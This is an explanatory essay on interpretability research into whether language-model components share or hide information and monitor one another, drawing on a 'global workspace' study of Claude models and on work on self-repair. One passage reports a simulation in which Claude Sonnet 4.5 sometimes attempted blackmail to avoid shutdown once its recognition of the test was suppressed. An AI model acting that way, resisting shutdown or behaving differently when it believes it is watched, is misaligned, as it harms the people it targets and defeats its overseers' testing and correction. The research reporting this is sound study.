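A component can lower the average loss and still raise it on some texts. Suppose 90 percent of the training data is computer code and 10 percent is personal letters. A component that lowers the loss by 0.02 on code and raises it by 0.05 on letters changes the average by 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.013, so training tends to keep it. For someone who uses the model only to write letters, the component makes predictions worse on average. Later training stages can create the same mismatch by introducing a new objective.

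This is the most plausible way for a component in an ordinary language model to work against the rest, because it can happen even when all the components are trained on the same loss. But causing harm on unfamiliar data does not mean that the component has a goal. The thermostat connected to a cooler makes a cold room colder by applying the rule that used to work.

Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a further test. An experimenter could find a text on which a component raises the loss, then change how later layers respond to the component's output without changing its own weights. The model would have to generate more text so that the component could receive evidence of the change at later positions. If the component then altered its output in ways that restored its earlier effect, and kept doing so even though this worsened the model's performance, it would be reasonable to describe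 it as pursuing a goal of its own.

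## How much of a language model's internal information is broadcast

Whether a signal in the residual stream counts as public depends on how many components respond to it, which researchers can measure. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for widely read signals in several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found a small set of representations that a model can put into words, reason with and pass between many of its parts. Most of the information in the stream lies outside this set, but some of that information still influences what the model writes.

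### Global workspace theory

The idea behind the study comes from a theory of consciousness that the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In his theory, the brain consists of specialised processors, for vision, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely in isolation but are connected by a shared workspace. When information enters the workspace, all the processors receive it and the person becomes conscious of it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long-range connections carry out this broadcast. As Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the theory predicts that the workspace can hold only a little information, and that information enters it suddenly and completely, an event called ignition. In game-theoretic terms, a processor's results are private until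 they enter the workspace.

### The Jacobian lens

To find candidates for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues looked for vectors that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the final stream changes per unit of change in each number of $h_{\ell,t}$. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand short texts:

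$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens then converts any stream vector at that layer into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's final matrix and "norm" is the usual rescaling step. The lens effectively replaces all the later layers with one average matrix.

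Averaging reduces the influence of effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose pushing along one direction raises the score for "river" by 6 in one text and does nothing in five others, while pushing along another direction raises it by 2 in all six. The averages are 1 and 2, so the lens gives more weight to the direction that works across texts. Averaging gives each token one direction per layer, called its J-lens vector.

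The words that score highest often appear in neither the text nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and in the middle layers the lens shows "spider". To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the two words, and let $c = V^\dagger h$ be the amounts of each in the stream, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap is

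$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where σ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the stream contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 and 5 afterwards, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model answered "6". On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the bridge entity changed the answer to the matching one in 70 percent of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

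### A sparse set of directions

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce any stream vector at all. A subspace containing them would therefore typically be the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space by allowing only a few J-lens vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts:

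$$\mathcal J_k = \bigcup_{|S| = k} \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, and $S$ is any set of $k$ tokens.

The smallest interesting case has a two-dimensional stream, three J-lens vectors at 120 degrees to each other, and $k = 1$. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. If one vector is (1, 0) and the stream is at (1, 0.5), the nearest point on any ray is (1, 0), so this is the stream's J-space component. The remaining (0, 0.5) lies outside the J-space, even though a mixture of two J-lens vectors could reproduce it.

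J-space content therefore shares its dimensions with everything else in a language model, as one would expect with superposition. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with the brain, where their theory predicts neurons specialised for the workspace. Some components may not read the direction of a given J-space signal, so being in the J-space does not by itself make a signal public.

### One vector, many uses

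If a signal is broadcast, components that do different jobs should all be able to use it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask for different facts about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. They made the same swap in every prompt, replacing the "France" vector with another country's, such as China's. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

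The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The matching answer became the model's top choice in 76 of them. When the researchers removed and added twice as much of each vector, this rose to 101. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries, 34 of the 96 with months or animals, and none of the 48 with number words.

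Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present. For number words, the model may calculate outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers along directions that do not match the vectors for number tokens. The country results are strong evidence of a shared signal, because the circuits that retrieve capitals and those that retrieve languages respond to the same vector. For these questions, then, neither set of circuits has private information about which country the question is about.

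In another experiment, on 90 two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues found a vector for the bridge entity without using the lens, then separated its J-space component from the rest. This component typically made up about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of cases, and in 6 percent when the researchers also held the concept's J-space amounts fixed. Much of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers converting it into J-space content.

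The same vector can also serve different purposes at different depths. In one test, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model had to name a different country. Removing the "France" vector from layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. Removing it from layers between 75% and 92% made "France" less likely under both instructions. Apparently, earlier components used the vector to avoid the word before later ones used it to produce the word.

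### Amplification and relay

Broadcast should also be visible in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP layer responds to a direction $v$ compared with random directions $u$ of the same length:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_u \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u) \rVert}.$$

For J-lens vectors, the gain was about 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For the directions in which individual neurons write, the gain stayed near 1 throughout. The measure is approximate because an MLP layer normally receives $v$ mixed with everything else in the stream.

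A high gain could come from a few very responsive neurons, so the researchers also compared individual neurons' weights with two equally large groups of directions: J-lens vectors and the weights of neurons in neighbouring layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15 percent of neurons in the early layers and 60 to 65 percent in the middle layers. Many neurons' weights therefore match this shared format more closely than they match the signals of other individual neurons. This fits the view that ordinary neuron outputs are read only to a limited extent, although a particular output could still have one strongly responsive reader even if the average gain is near 1.

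Attention heads carry J-space content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors and on whether it preserves their identity, meaning, for example, that the vector for "France" comes out closer to "France" than to other words. They used the term "broadcast heads" for the top 1 percent of heads in the middle layers. As a control, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which keeps the angles between them but points them in arbitrary directions. No heads transmitted the rotated vectors comparably well.

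They then switched off the broadcast heads and repeated an experiment on implanted concepts, in which they add a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the stream throughout the user's message and ask the model to say what thought it detects. The rate of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09, but did not fall when they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. In ordinary text, switching off the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. The model therefore depends heavily on a few broadcast heads to report implanted concepts, but not for most next-word predictions.

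### Limits on what is broadcast

Most information in the stream does not take this form. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of the stream until adding another improved it no more than adding a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors, which together never explained more than 10 percent of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits stream vectors into a large dictionary of features. After they excluded features that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15 percent of the remaining features lined up with the J-space. Many of the others recorded details of syntax and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

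Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache had thought 25 rather high compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory, and they suggest that many of the vectors are facets of one thought. When the model read a list of animals, the J-space soon contained nearly all the animal words on the list, including those the model had not yet read. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared within a few words. With lists of unrelated words, the J-space contained only about six of the words read so far at any point across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in a single layer.

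Different contents also compete to some extent. The researchers asked the model to keep two things in mind while copying a sentence. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared together about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to a sum appeared at the same token only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control. The answer appeared at least once in 95 percent of trials when the sum was the only task, but in 72 percent when the model was also asked to keep a concept in mind.

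The lens shows meaningful words only between about layers 38 and 92. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and those in the final layers turn into predictions of the next token. Results appear in the order the model computes them. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", 21 reached the top of the readings at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Components before layer 71 could not have used a broadcast of 21 at that position, so even with broadcasting, components at different depths have different information available to them.

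Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether early layers really lack shared content or the lens fails to read it. They found independent evidence of a change at about layer 38 by blending the input vectors of two countries, $e_A$ and $e_B$, in ordinary sentences:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

In early layers, the stream moved gradually from one country to the other as α rose. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. Dehaene and Naccache had objected that an earlier draft did not show ignition, and the later experiment partly addresses their objection. They still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated, and it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace. If later layers do switch sharply between countries, components in early layers can distinguish slight ambiguity from strong ambiguity better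 than later components can.

### Information used without broadcast

Some information guides a model's output without entering the J-space. To continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length, the model has to track how many characters it has written on each line. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model such passages with three tasks. In each task, they also tried to change the count by replacing J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The table shows one example.

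| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks lines at about the right length | No change |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across 11 passages, the model used the count to place line breaks whether or not the count was in the J-space. It moved the count there when it had to report the count or use it in a further step.

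A signal can also be in the J-space without being used for a given task. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it kept writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. Results were similar across eight passages. The circuits that continue a text evidently use something else in the stream to identify its language.

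The content inside the J-space can even conflict with the content outside it. When the model was asked to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" appeared in its J-space, but the rest of its representation barely moved towards that of real Python code. For a sentence in the past tense, the part of the stream outside the J-space clearly represented the tense, but "past" ranked far down in the lens. A component that reads mainly J-space content would therefore have different information about the same text from one that reads mainly the rest.

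Removing J-space content affects some abilities much more than others. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the largest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as usual. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold. In a summary of the work, Anthropic states that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

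### Hidden from the user but shared inside

Information can be absent from a model's answer and still be available to many of its components. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model then ignored the results without mentioning that it distrusted them. Its suspicion was nevertheless in the format that its components share most widely.

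Such content can affect behaviour. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Normally it attempted this in none of 180 runs, and in 71 percent of runs its reasoning stated that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model identified the test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, cautions that removing these vectors may simply stop the model from writing certain words, which would then change the rest of its reasoning.

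### Why absence from the J-space is not proof of privacy

The lens may miss some widely shared content because it has vectors only for single tokens, and many words consist of several. For photosynthesis, for example, the lens can show at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool that finds directions for whole words. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, they used this tool to replace the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, and the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the first token of each name did not have this effect. Because the J-space is incomplete in this way, measurements based on it probably miss some of what the model broadcasts.

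Many components can also read content that lies outside the J-space. The character count affects line breaks, so at least some later components respond to it, and the experiment does not show that others cannot. The model can report the count when asked, which suggests that the information is accessible, but the tasks were separate runs, and the model may have computed the count differently when it had to state it.

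In global workspace theory, private information is held in isolated processors. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space happens in "clearly encapsulated modules that serve specific functions". If there are no such modules, content outside the J-space need not belong to any one component. It may be information that one attention head passes to another, or a signal that half the model reads but that is hard to put into words.

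Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add that "broadcast" itself becomes less clear without modules. In the original theory, workspace content reaches every module, even if some computations inside a module don't use it. In a language model, there may be many circuits that the J-space does not affect and that belong to no module. The commentary distinguishes three claims of increasing strength:

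- **Privileged set.** Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- **Privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified whole, for example by sharing the mechanisms that let them in and pass them on.
- **Workspace.** The stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including modules and broadcast to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for a stream. If there is only a set, different components could read different signals. For example, circuits for arithmetic might read one group of J-lens vectors and circuits for creative writing another. Each signal would then be shared among the components that read it, but other components might lack the information.

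Nanda argues that a signal should take a shared form when many circuits produce and use it. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts before it has computed which of them will be useful. Many circuits may produce "basketball", and many may need it later, so it helps if they all use the same direction. But if only one circuit reads "basketball" from one particular other circuit, the two may use a direction of their own. Private information in a language model is probably most likely to be found in such pairs, and a lens based on average effects on the output could easily miss it. The low-rank signals between heads in GPT-2 small are possible examples, if no other component reads them.

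Circuits also have to come to use the same direction, which Nanda describes as a coordination problem because almost any direction would work if they all used it. Training might converge on the direction linked to saying the word, because that link recurs across many texts while other influences cancel out. This explanation does not require separate payoffs. Gurnee and colleagues found a working J-space even in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so training on next-word prediction was enough to produce a shared format.

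### Replication and criticism

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They built their lens from only 25 texts. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling it to hold something in mind was moderately successful at changing what the lens showed. The layers divided into bands, though less clearly than in Claude. Tests in several languages and on misspelled words also worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

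The two-hop results were harder to interpret. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge entity. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, replacing "France" may change the answer only because it also replaces part of "Paris". This explanation is less likely for Claude, where swaps of the bridge entity took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer.

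Nanda finds the overall evidence for a shared working memory convincing but is less sure about the details of its structure, which may not carry over to other models. His list of replicated experiments does not include the measurements of MLP gain or broadcast heads, which are the most direct evidence that many components read J-space content.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the method. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and warns of the risks of focusing on what a model can put into words. He argues that no single experiment or control in the study can answer his criticism, because they all rely on the J-space. His objection is to what the study implies about consciousness, and one can count how many neurons line up with a vector without deciding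 whether the model is conscious.

Butlin and colleagues raise a related problem that does affect the evidence of broadcast. The lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's output, so these vectors are likely to have large effects inside the model too, even if they have little else in common. Part of the high MLP gain may therefore result from how the vectors were selected. This objection applies less to the swaps between countries. The lens selects the vector for "China" because it makes the model more likely to output "China", which does not guarantee that the same vector will change the output to "Beijing" for one question and "Asia" for another.

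## Whether components can monitor one another

Many components may read a signal without being able to tell whether the component that sent it was working properly. Cooperation among players with separate payoffs often depends on this kind of information. In a repeated game, players can cooperate because each expects the others to respond if someone fails to do their part. They can respond together if they all observe the same signal of a failure, but if each observes a separate signal, a player who notices a failure may not know whether anyone else did.

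### Two readers of one component

Suppose a component fails one time in ten, and two later components, A and B, read its output. Each misreads it one time in twenty, taking a failure for a success or a success for a failure, and their errors are independent. A can register a failure in two ways. It correctly reads a real failure with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and it raises a false alarm with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. These add up to 0.14, so

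$$P(\text{failure is real} \mid A \text{ registers it}) = \frac{0.095}{0.14} \approx 0.68.$$

B registers a failure with probability 0.95 if it is real and 0.05 if it isn't. When A has registered a failure, the probability that B has too is therefore

$$0.68 \times 0.95 + 0.32 \times 0.05 \approx 0.66.$$

Suppose each reader can stop relying on the component. A reader gains 1 if both stop, but loses 3 if it stops alone. If B stops whenever it registers a failure, A's expected payoff from stopping is 0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 3 = −0.36. A does better to keep relying on the component, even though the failure is probably real.

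If A and B always made the same mistakes at the same time, a failure that A registers would still be real only 68 percent of the time, but B would always have registered it too. Stopping would then be worth 1 to each. Coordination therefore depends on whether the readers agree, not on whether they are right.

### Almost-public monitoring

Mailath and Morris studied what happens when players have separate signals that nearly always agree. They call monitoring almost public if it is close to some form of public monitoring, with a small number ε measuring the gap. Each signal must be about as likely to reach all the players as it would be under public monitoring. A player $i$ who observes signal $y$ must also be able to count on the others having observed it:

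$$P(\text{all others observe } y \mid i \text{ observes } y) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

This must hold whatever actions the players take. In the two-reader example, ε would have to be at least 0.34, so the monitoring is far from almost public. If each reader made only one mistake in a thousand, the 66 percent would rise to 99 percent.

Even a tiny chance that players observe different signals can destroy cooperation if they have long memories. Under a well-known strategy called the grim trigger, a player cooperates until the first bad signal and then defects forever. Suppose a good signal has probability 0.5 when one of two players defects and 0.25 when both do. Player 1 observes a bad signal and starts defecting, but there is one chance in a thousand that player 2 observed a good signal and is still cooperating. If player 1 then observes a run of good signals, each one roughly doubles the odds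 that player 2 is still cooperating. The odds are about even after ten good signals and about a thousand to one after twenty. Eventually player 1 would do better to cooperate again, but under the grim trigger player 1 must keep defecting. The strategy is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however small the initial chance that the signals differ. The example comes from *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (1999), an earlier paper by the same two economists.

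Strategies with bounded recall, in which only the last few signals affect what a player does, avoid this problem. An example is the rule "withhold cooperation if any of the last three signals was bad". Mailath and Morris proved that if every player strictly prefers to follow such a strategy under public monitoring, it remains an equilibrium when monitoring is close enough to public. They also proved that many strategies in which early signals can affect behaviour indefinitely stop being equilibria when at least one player's private signals are varied enough. Their results don't cover strategies in which players randomise. Mailath and Morris see the failures as a reason for players to communicate publicly.

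Components could coordinate in this way only if their readings of a failure almost always agreed and their responses depended only on recent readings.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

Most of the evidence that components respond to each other's failures comes from ablation experiments, in which researchers cause the failures. They replace a component's output with zeros, an average, or its output on another text, then look for changes in the rest of the model.

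*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied this method to GPT-2 small, using sentences with a repeated name, like the earlier one about Anna and Tom. Heads called name movers normally copy the other name, "Anna", to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that do not normally copy the name took over. The researchers called these backup name movers. Another group, the negative name movers, lowered the score for "Anna". The researchers speculated that this guards against confident mistakes.

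McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model did this even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Some researchers had attributed backups to dropout.

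The negative heads have a more general function. After "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". A head in layer 10 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) removed everything this head did except suppress such copies, and 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

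Copy suppression can look like repair because, if an earlier head stops copying a name, the negative heads have less to suppress, and the name's score falls by less than the copying head had contributed. On the name sentences, two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the repair. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more, while the backup heads attend to it less and so add less to its score. The two negative heads also respond to each other. The layer 10 head usually leaves less for the layer 11 head to suppress, so the layer 11 head often suppresses more when researchers ablate the layer 10 head.

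Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended these tests to single heads and ordinary text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the model makes up for when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the model did better without the head. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all these results.

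### Normalisation and redundancy

Some self-repair does not involve any response from another component. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the stream vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head often makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. According to Rushing and Nanda, the change in the right token's score is

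$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the model makes up for 0.29 of the lost 0.5 even though every other component's output stays the same. Rushing and Nanda observed this with heads so late in a model that only the rescaling step could compensate for their removal. By their rough estimate, rescaling makes up for 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average. They warn that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting a model into states that no text would produce.

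Redundancy is another explanation that doesn't require one component to detect a change in another. If two heads both write the answer and either would be enough, removing one changes little, even though the other's output stays the same.

More recent experiments show that neither explanation covers everything. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the name sentences in GPT-2 small. The right name's lead over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing the three main name movers changed it by only 0.28. A backup should matter more once the name movers are gone, so they measured how much ablating each remaining head changed the output with and without the name movers. When they ranked the heads by the increase in this effect, a randomly chosen known backup came above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time.

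They repeated the test with other sets of three heads, choosing from 5,000 random sets the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With those heads removed, the same ranking picked out the backups no better than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to any general disturbance of the same size. Holding the normalisation fixed made the backups stand out more clearly.

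Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while keeping the heads their method identified from changing their normal outputs. The right name's lead fell sharply. If these heads had been merely redundant, holding their outputs at normal would have made no difference, so the repair must depend on a change in those outputs.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides repair into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in the other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97, and the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of that. Repair also occurred when heads stayed active but were less accurate because each weight was stored in only 4 bits. Such damage is probably closer to a real malfunction than complete removal is.

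### A constant response

A change in a backup component's output does not show that the backup switches on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is always present and ablation only makes it visible. They compare ablation to a single dose of a drug, which cannot show whether an effect grows steadily or begins at a threshold.

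They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They then set this signal to different strengths λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. For a later neuron or other single direction $r$, the contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

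$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

A neuron with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 2 − 2 = 0 when the signal is at normal strength, so it appears dormant. With the signal removed, it contributes 2 and appears to have taken over. At half strength it contributes 1, whereas a neuron that switched on only after a failure would still contribute nothing. The dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe could therefore follow the same rule.

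Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, so they worked against the main signal. They fitted the lines at strengths of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was about 9 percent of the range of the response. A direction's slope was usually steeper if its input weights lined up well with the output weights of the neuron that carried the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the effect in the cases they checked. On the name sentences, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven worked against the signal.

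This is the best available account of much self-repair, although it was tested mainly on one kind of question and on directions chosen for their link to words about truth. A component with a nonzero slope responds to what an earlier component wrote, and this is enough for monitoring in game theory, which requires only a signal that depends on another player's action. But the component responds to the strength of the signal, which can be low for reasons other than failure, so it does not detect failure specifically.

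Suppose a head writes a signal only when there is a name to copy, which is true of 10 percent of texts, and fails on 1 percent of those. When a later neuron receives no signal, the probability that the head has failed is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.001.$$

To detect the failure, the neuron would also need input showing that there was a name to copy. Backup heads may receive such input. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early component marks a task as needing to be done, and that the first head to do it also marks it as finished. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. But this cannot be how all heads work, since some, such as those that find the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

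### Corrections without ablation

Components also respond to each other when none is disabled. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of successive layers. In five of seven model families, many layers partly reversed the output of the layer just before them. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart did not show this tendency. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads.

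The correction depends directly on the earlier layer's output. When the researchers doubled that output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, some layers, especially early ones, wrote part of what was missing. Training produces this behaviour. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5 percent of the way through training, but did by 21 percent. The next layer also reverses some parts of the earlier output almost completely and strengthens others, rather than weakening all of it. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they have not tested this.

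*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after researchers added a vector to the stream, later layers gradually weakened the vector, and the stream moved back towards its undisturbed direction.

These responses may not identify which component made the mistake. Patrawala and colleagues say it is unclear how a layer could separate the previous layer's contribution from the rest of the sum in the stream. The layer may respond to a kind of content that usually needs removing, whichever component wrote it. In a game, this would be like a player noticing that money is missing from a shared account without finding out who took it.

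### Agreement between readers

All the components that read a head's output at the same depth and position receive the same vector, but the available evidence suggests that they use different parts of it, so they may respond differently when the head fails. McDougall and colleagues changed only the part of the name movers' signal that lies along the output direction for the name. The negative heads depend partly on this direction, while most of the backup heads hardly seem to use it, so the two groups respond to the same event through different signals.

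The neurons that compensate also vary with the text. Rushing and Nanda removed one head from a small model and listed, for each token, the ten neurons in the last layer that compensated most. No neuron was on the list for more than 16 percent of tokens.

This looks more like private monitoring than public monitoring, but it doesn't show how often two readers disagree. Their errors may be far from independent, because both compute their readings from the same vector. To apply the definition of almost-public monitoring, an experimenter would have to make a component fail at random, choose a threshold for each reader's response, and count how often one reader's response passes its threshold when the other's does.

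### What counts as a repetition

Mailath and Morris's results apply to games in which the same players act repeatedly and each can base its next action on its own past actions and signals. Three things in a language model could count as a round of such a game.

| Possible round | What carries over from earlier rounds | Main difference from a repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| A token | The text so far, with its cached keys and values | A head does not receive its own earlier outputs |
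| A pass over a new text | Nothing | There is no history to respond to |
| A training step | The weights | The training program makes every change |

Tokens are the most natural choice while a model is in use. A head in layer 12 can attend to earlier positions and respond to what a head in layer 9 wrote there. But in an ordinary transformer, the layer-9 head can receive its own past outputs and any reaction from layer 12 only through the tokens the model goes on to produce. Layer 12 could therefore reward or punish layer 9 only by influencing those tokens.

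A pass over a new text carries nothing over from earlier texts, so a series of unrelated texts is a series of separate games. Within a pass, later layers respond to earlier ones, but each component acts only once at each position, so the layers make successive moves in a single round.

Training steps come closest to a repeated game in one respect, because what happens in one step changes how components behave in the next. Real failures may also occur between steps. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent sometimes damages a component, in which case backups would be useful during training even if nothing breaks afterwards. This conjecture isn't necessary to explain the constant responses that Ahmad and colleagues found, because those responses affect the output on every text.

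Training also has a long memory. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the current weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all past updates, so an early signal can have lasting effects. This violates the condition of bounded recall. However, the theorems are about players who would switch strategies if they could gain by it, and weights don't do this.

### Punishment and reward

Fixed weights do not prevent a network from following a rule that resembles punishment. Grim trigger is also a fixed rule, and Mailath and Morris write such strategies as simple machines that change state when they receive certain signals. In principle, a later head could give no weight to an earlier head's output if the earlier head's signal had been wrong at any of the last three tokens.

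Punishment works by giving someone a reason to act differently, but a head with frozen weights cannot adapt to being ignored. The rule of ignoring a bad signal would protect the model's output without deterring the head that sent it. The same is true when a layer cancels what the previous layer wrote.

During training, something closer to a sanction can happen. Suppose a later neuron estimates a quantity with variance 1 from an earlier component's signal, which contains the quantity plus independent noise. To minimise the squared error, the neuron should multiply the signal by

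$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \text{noise variance}}.$$

If the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 1, the best $r$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Gradient descent would then reduce the earlier component's influence, much as people rely less on a colleague who keeps making mistakes. The lower weight gives the best estimate, and it does not make the earlier component worse off, because the two components share one loss.

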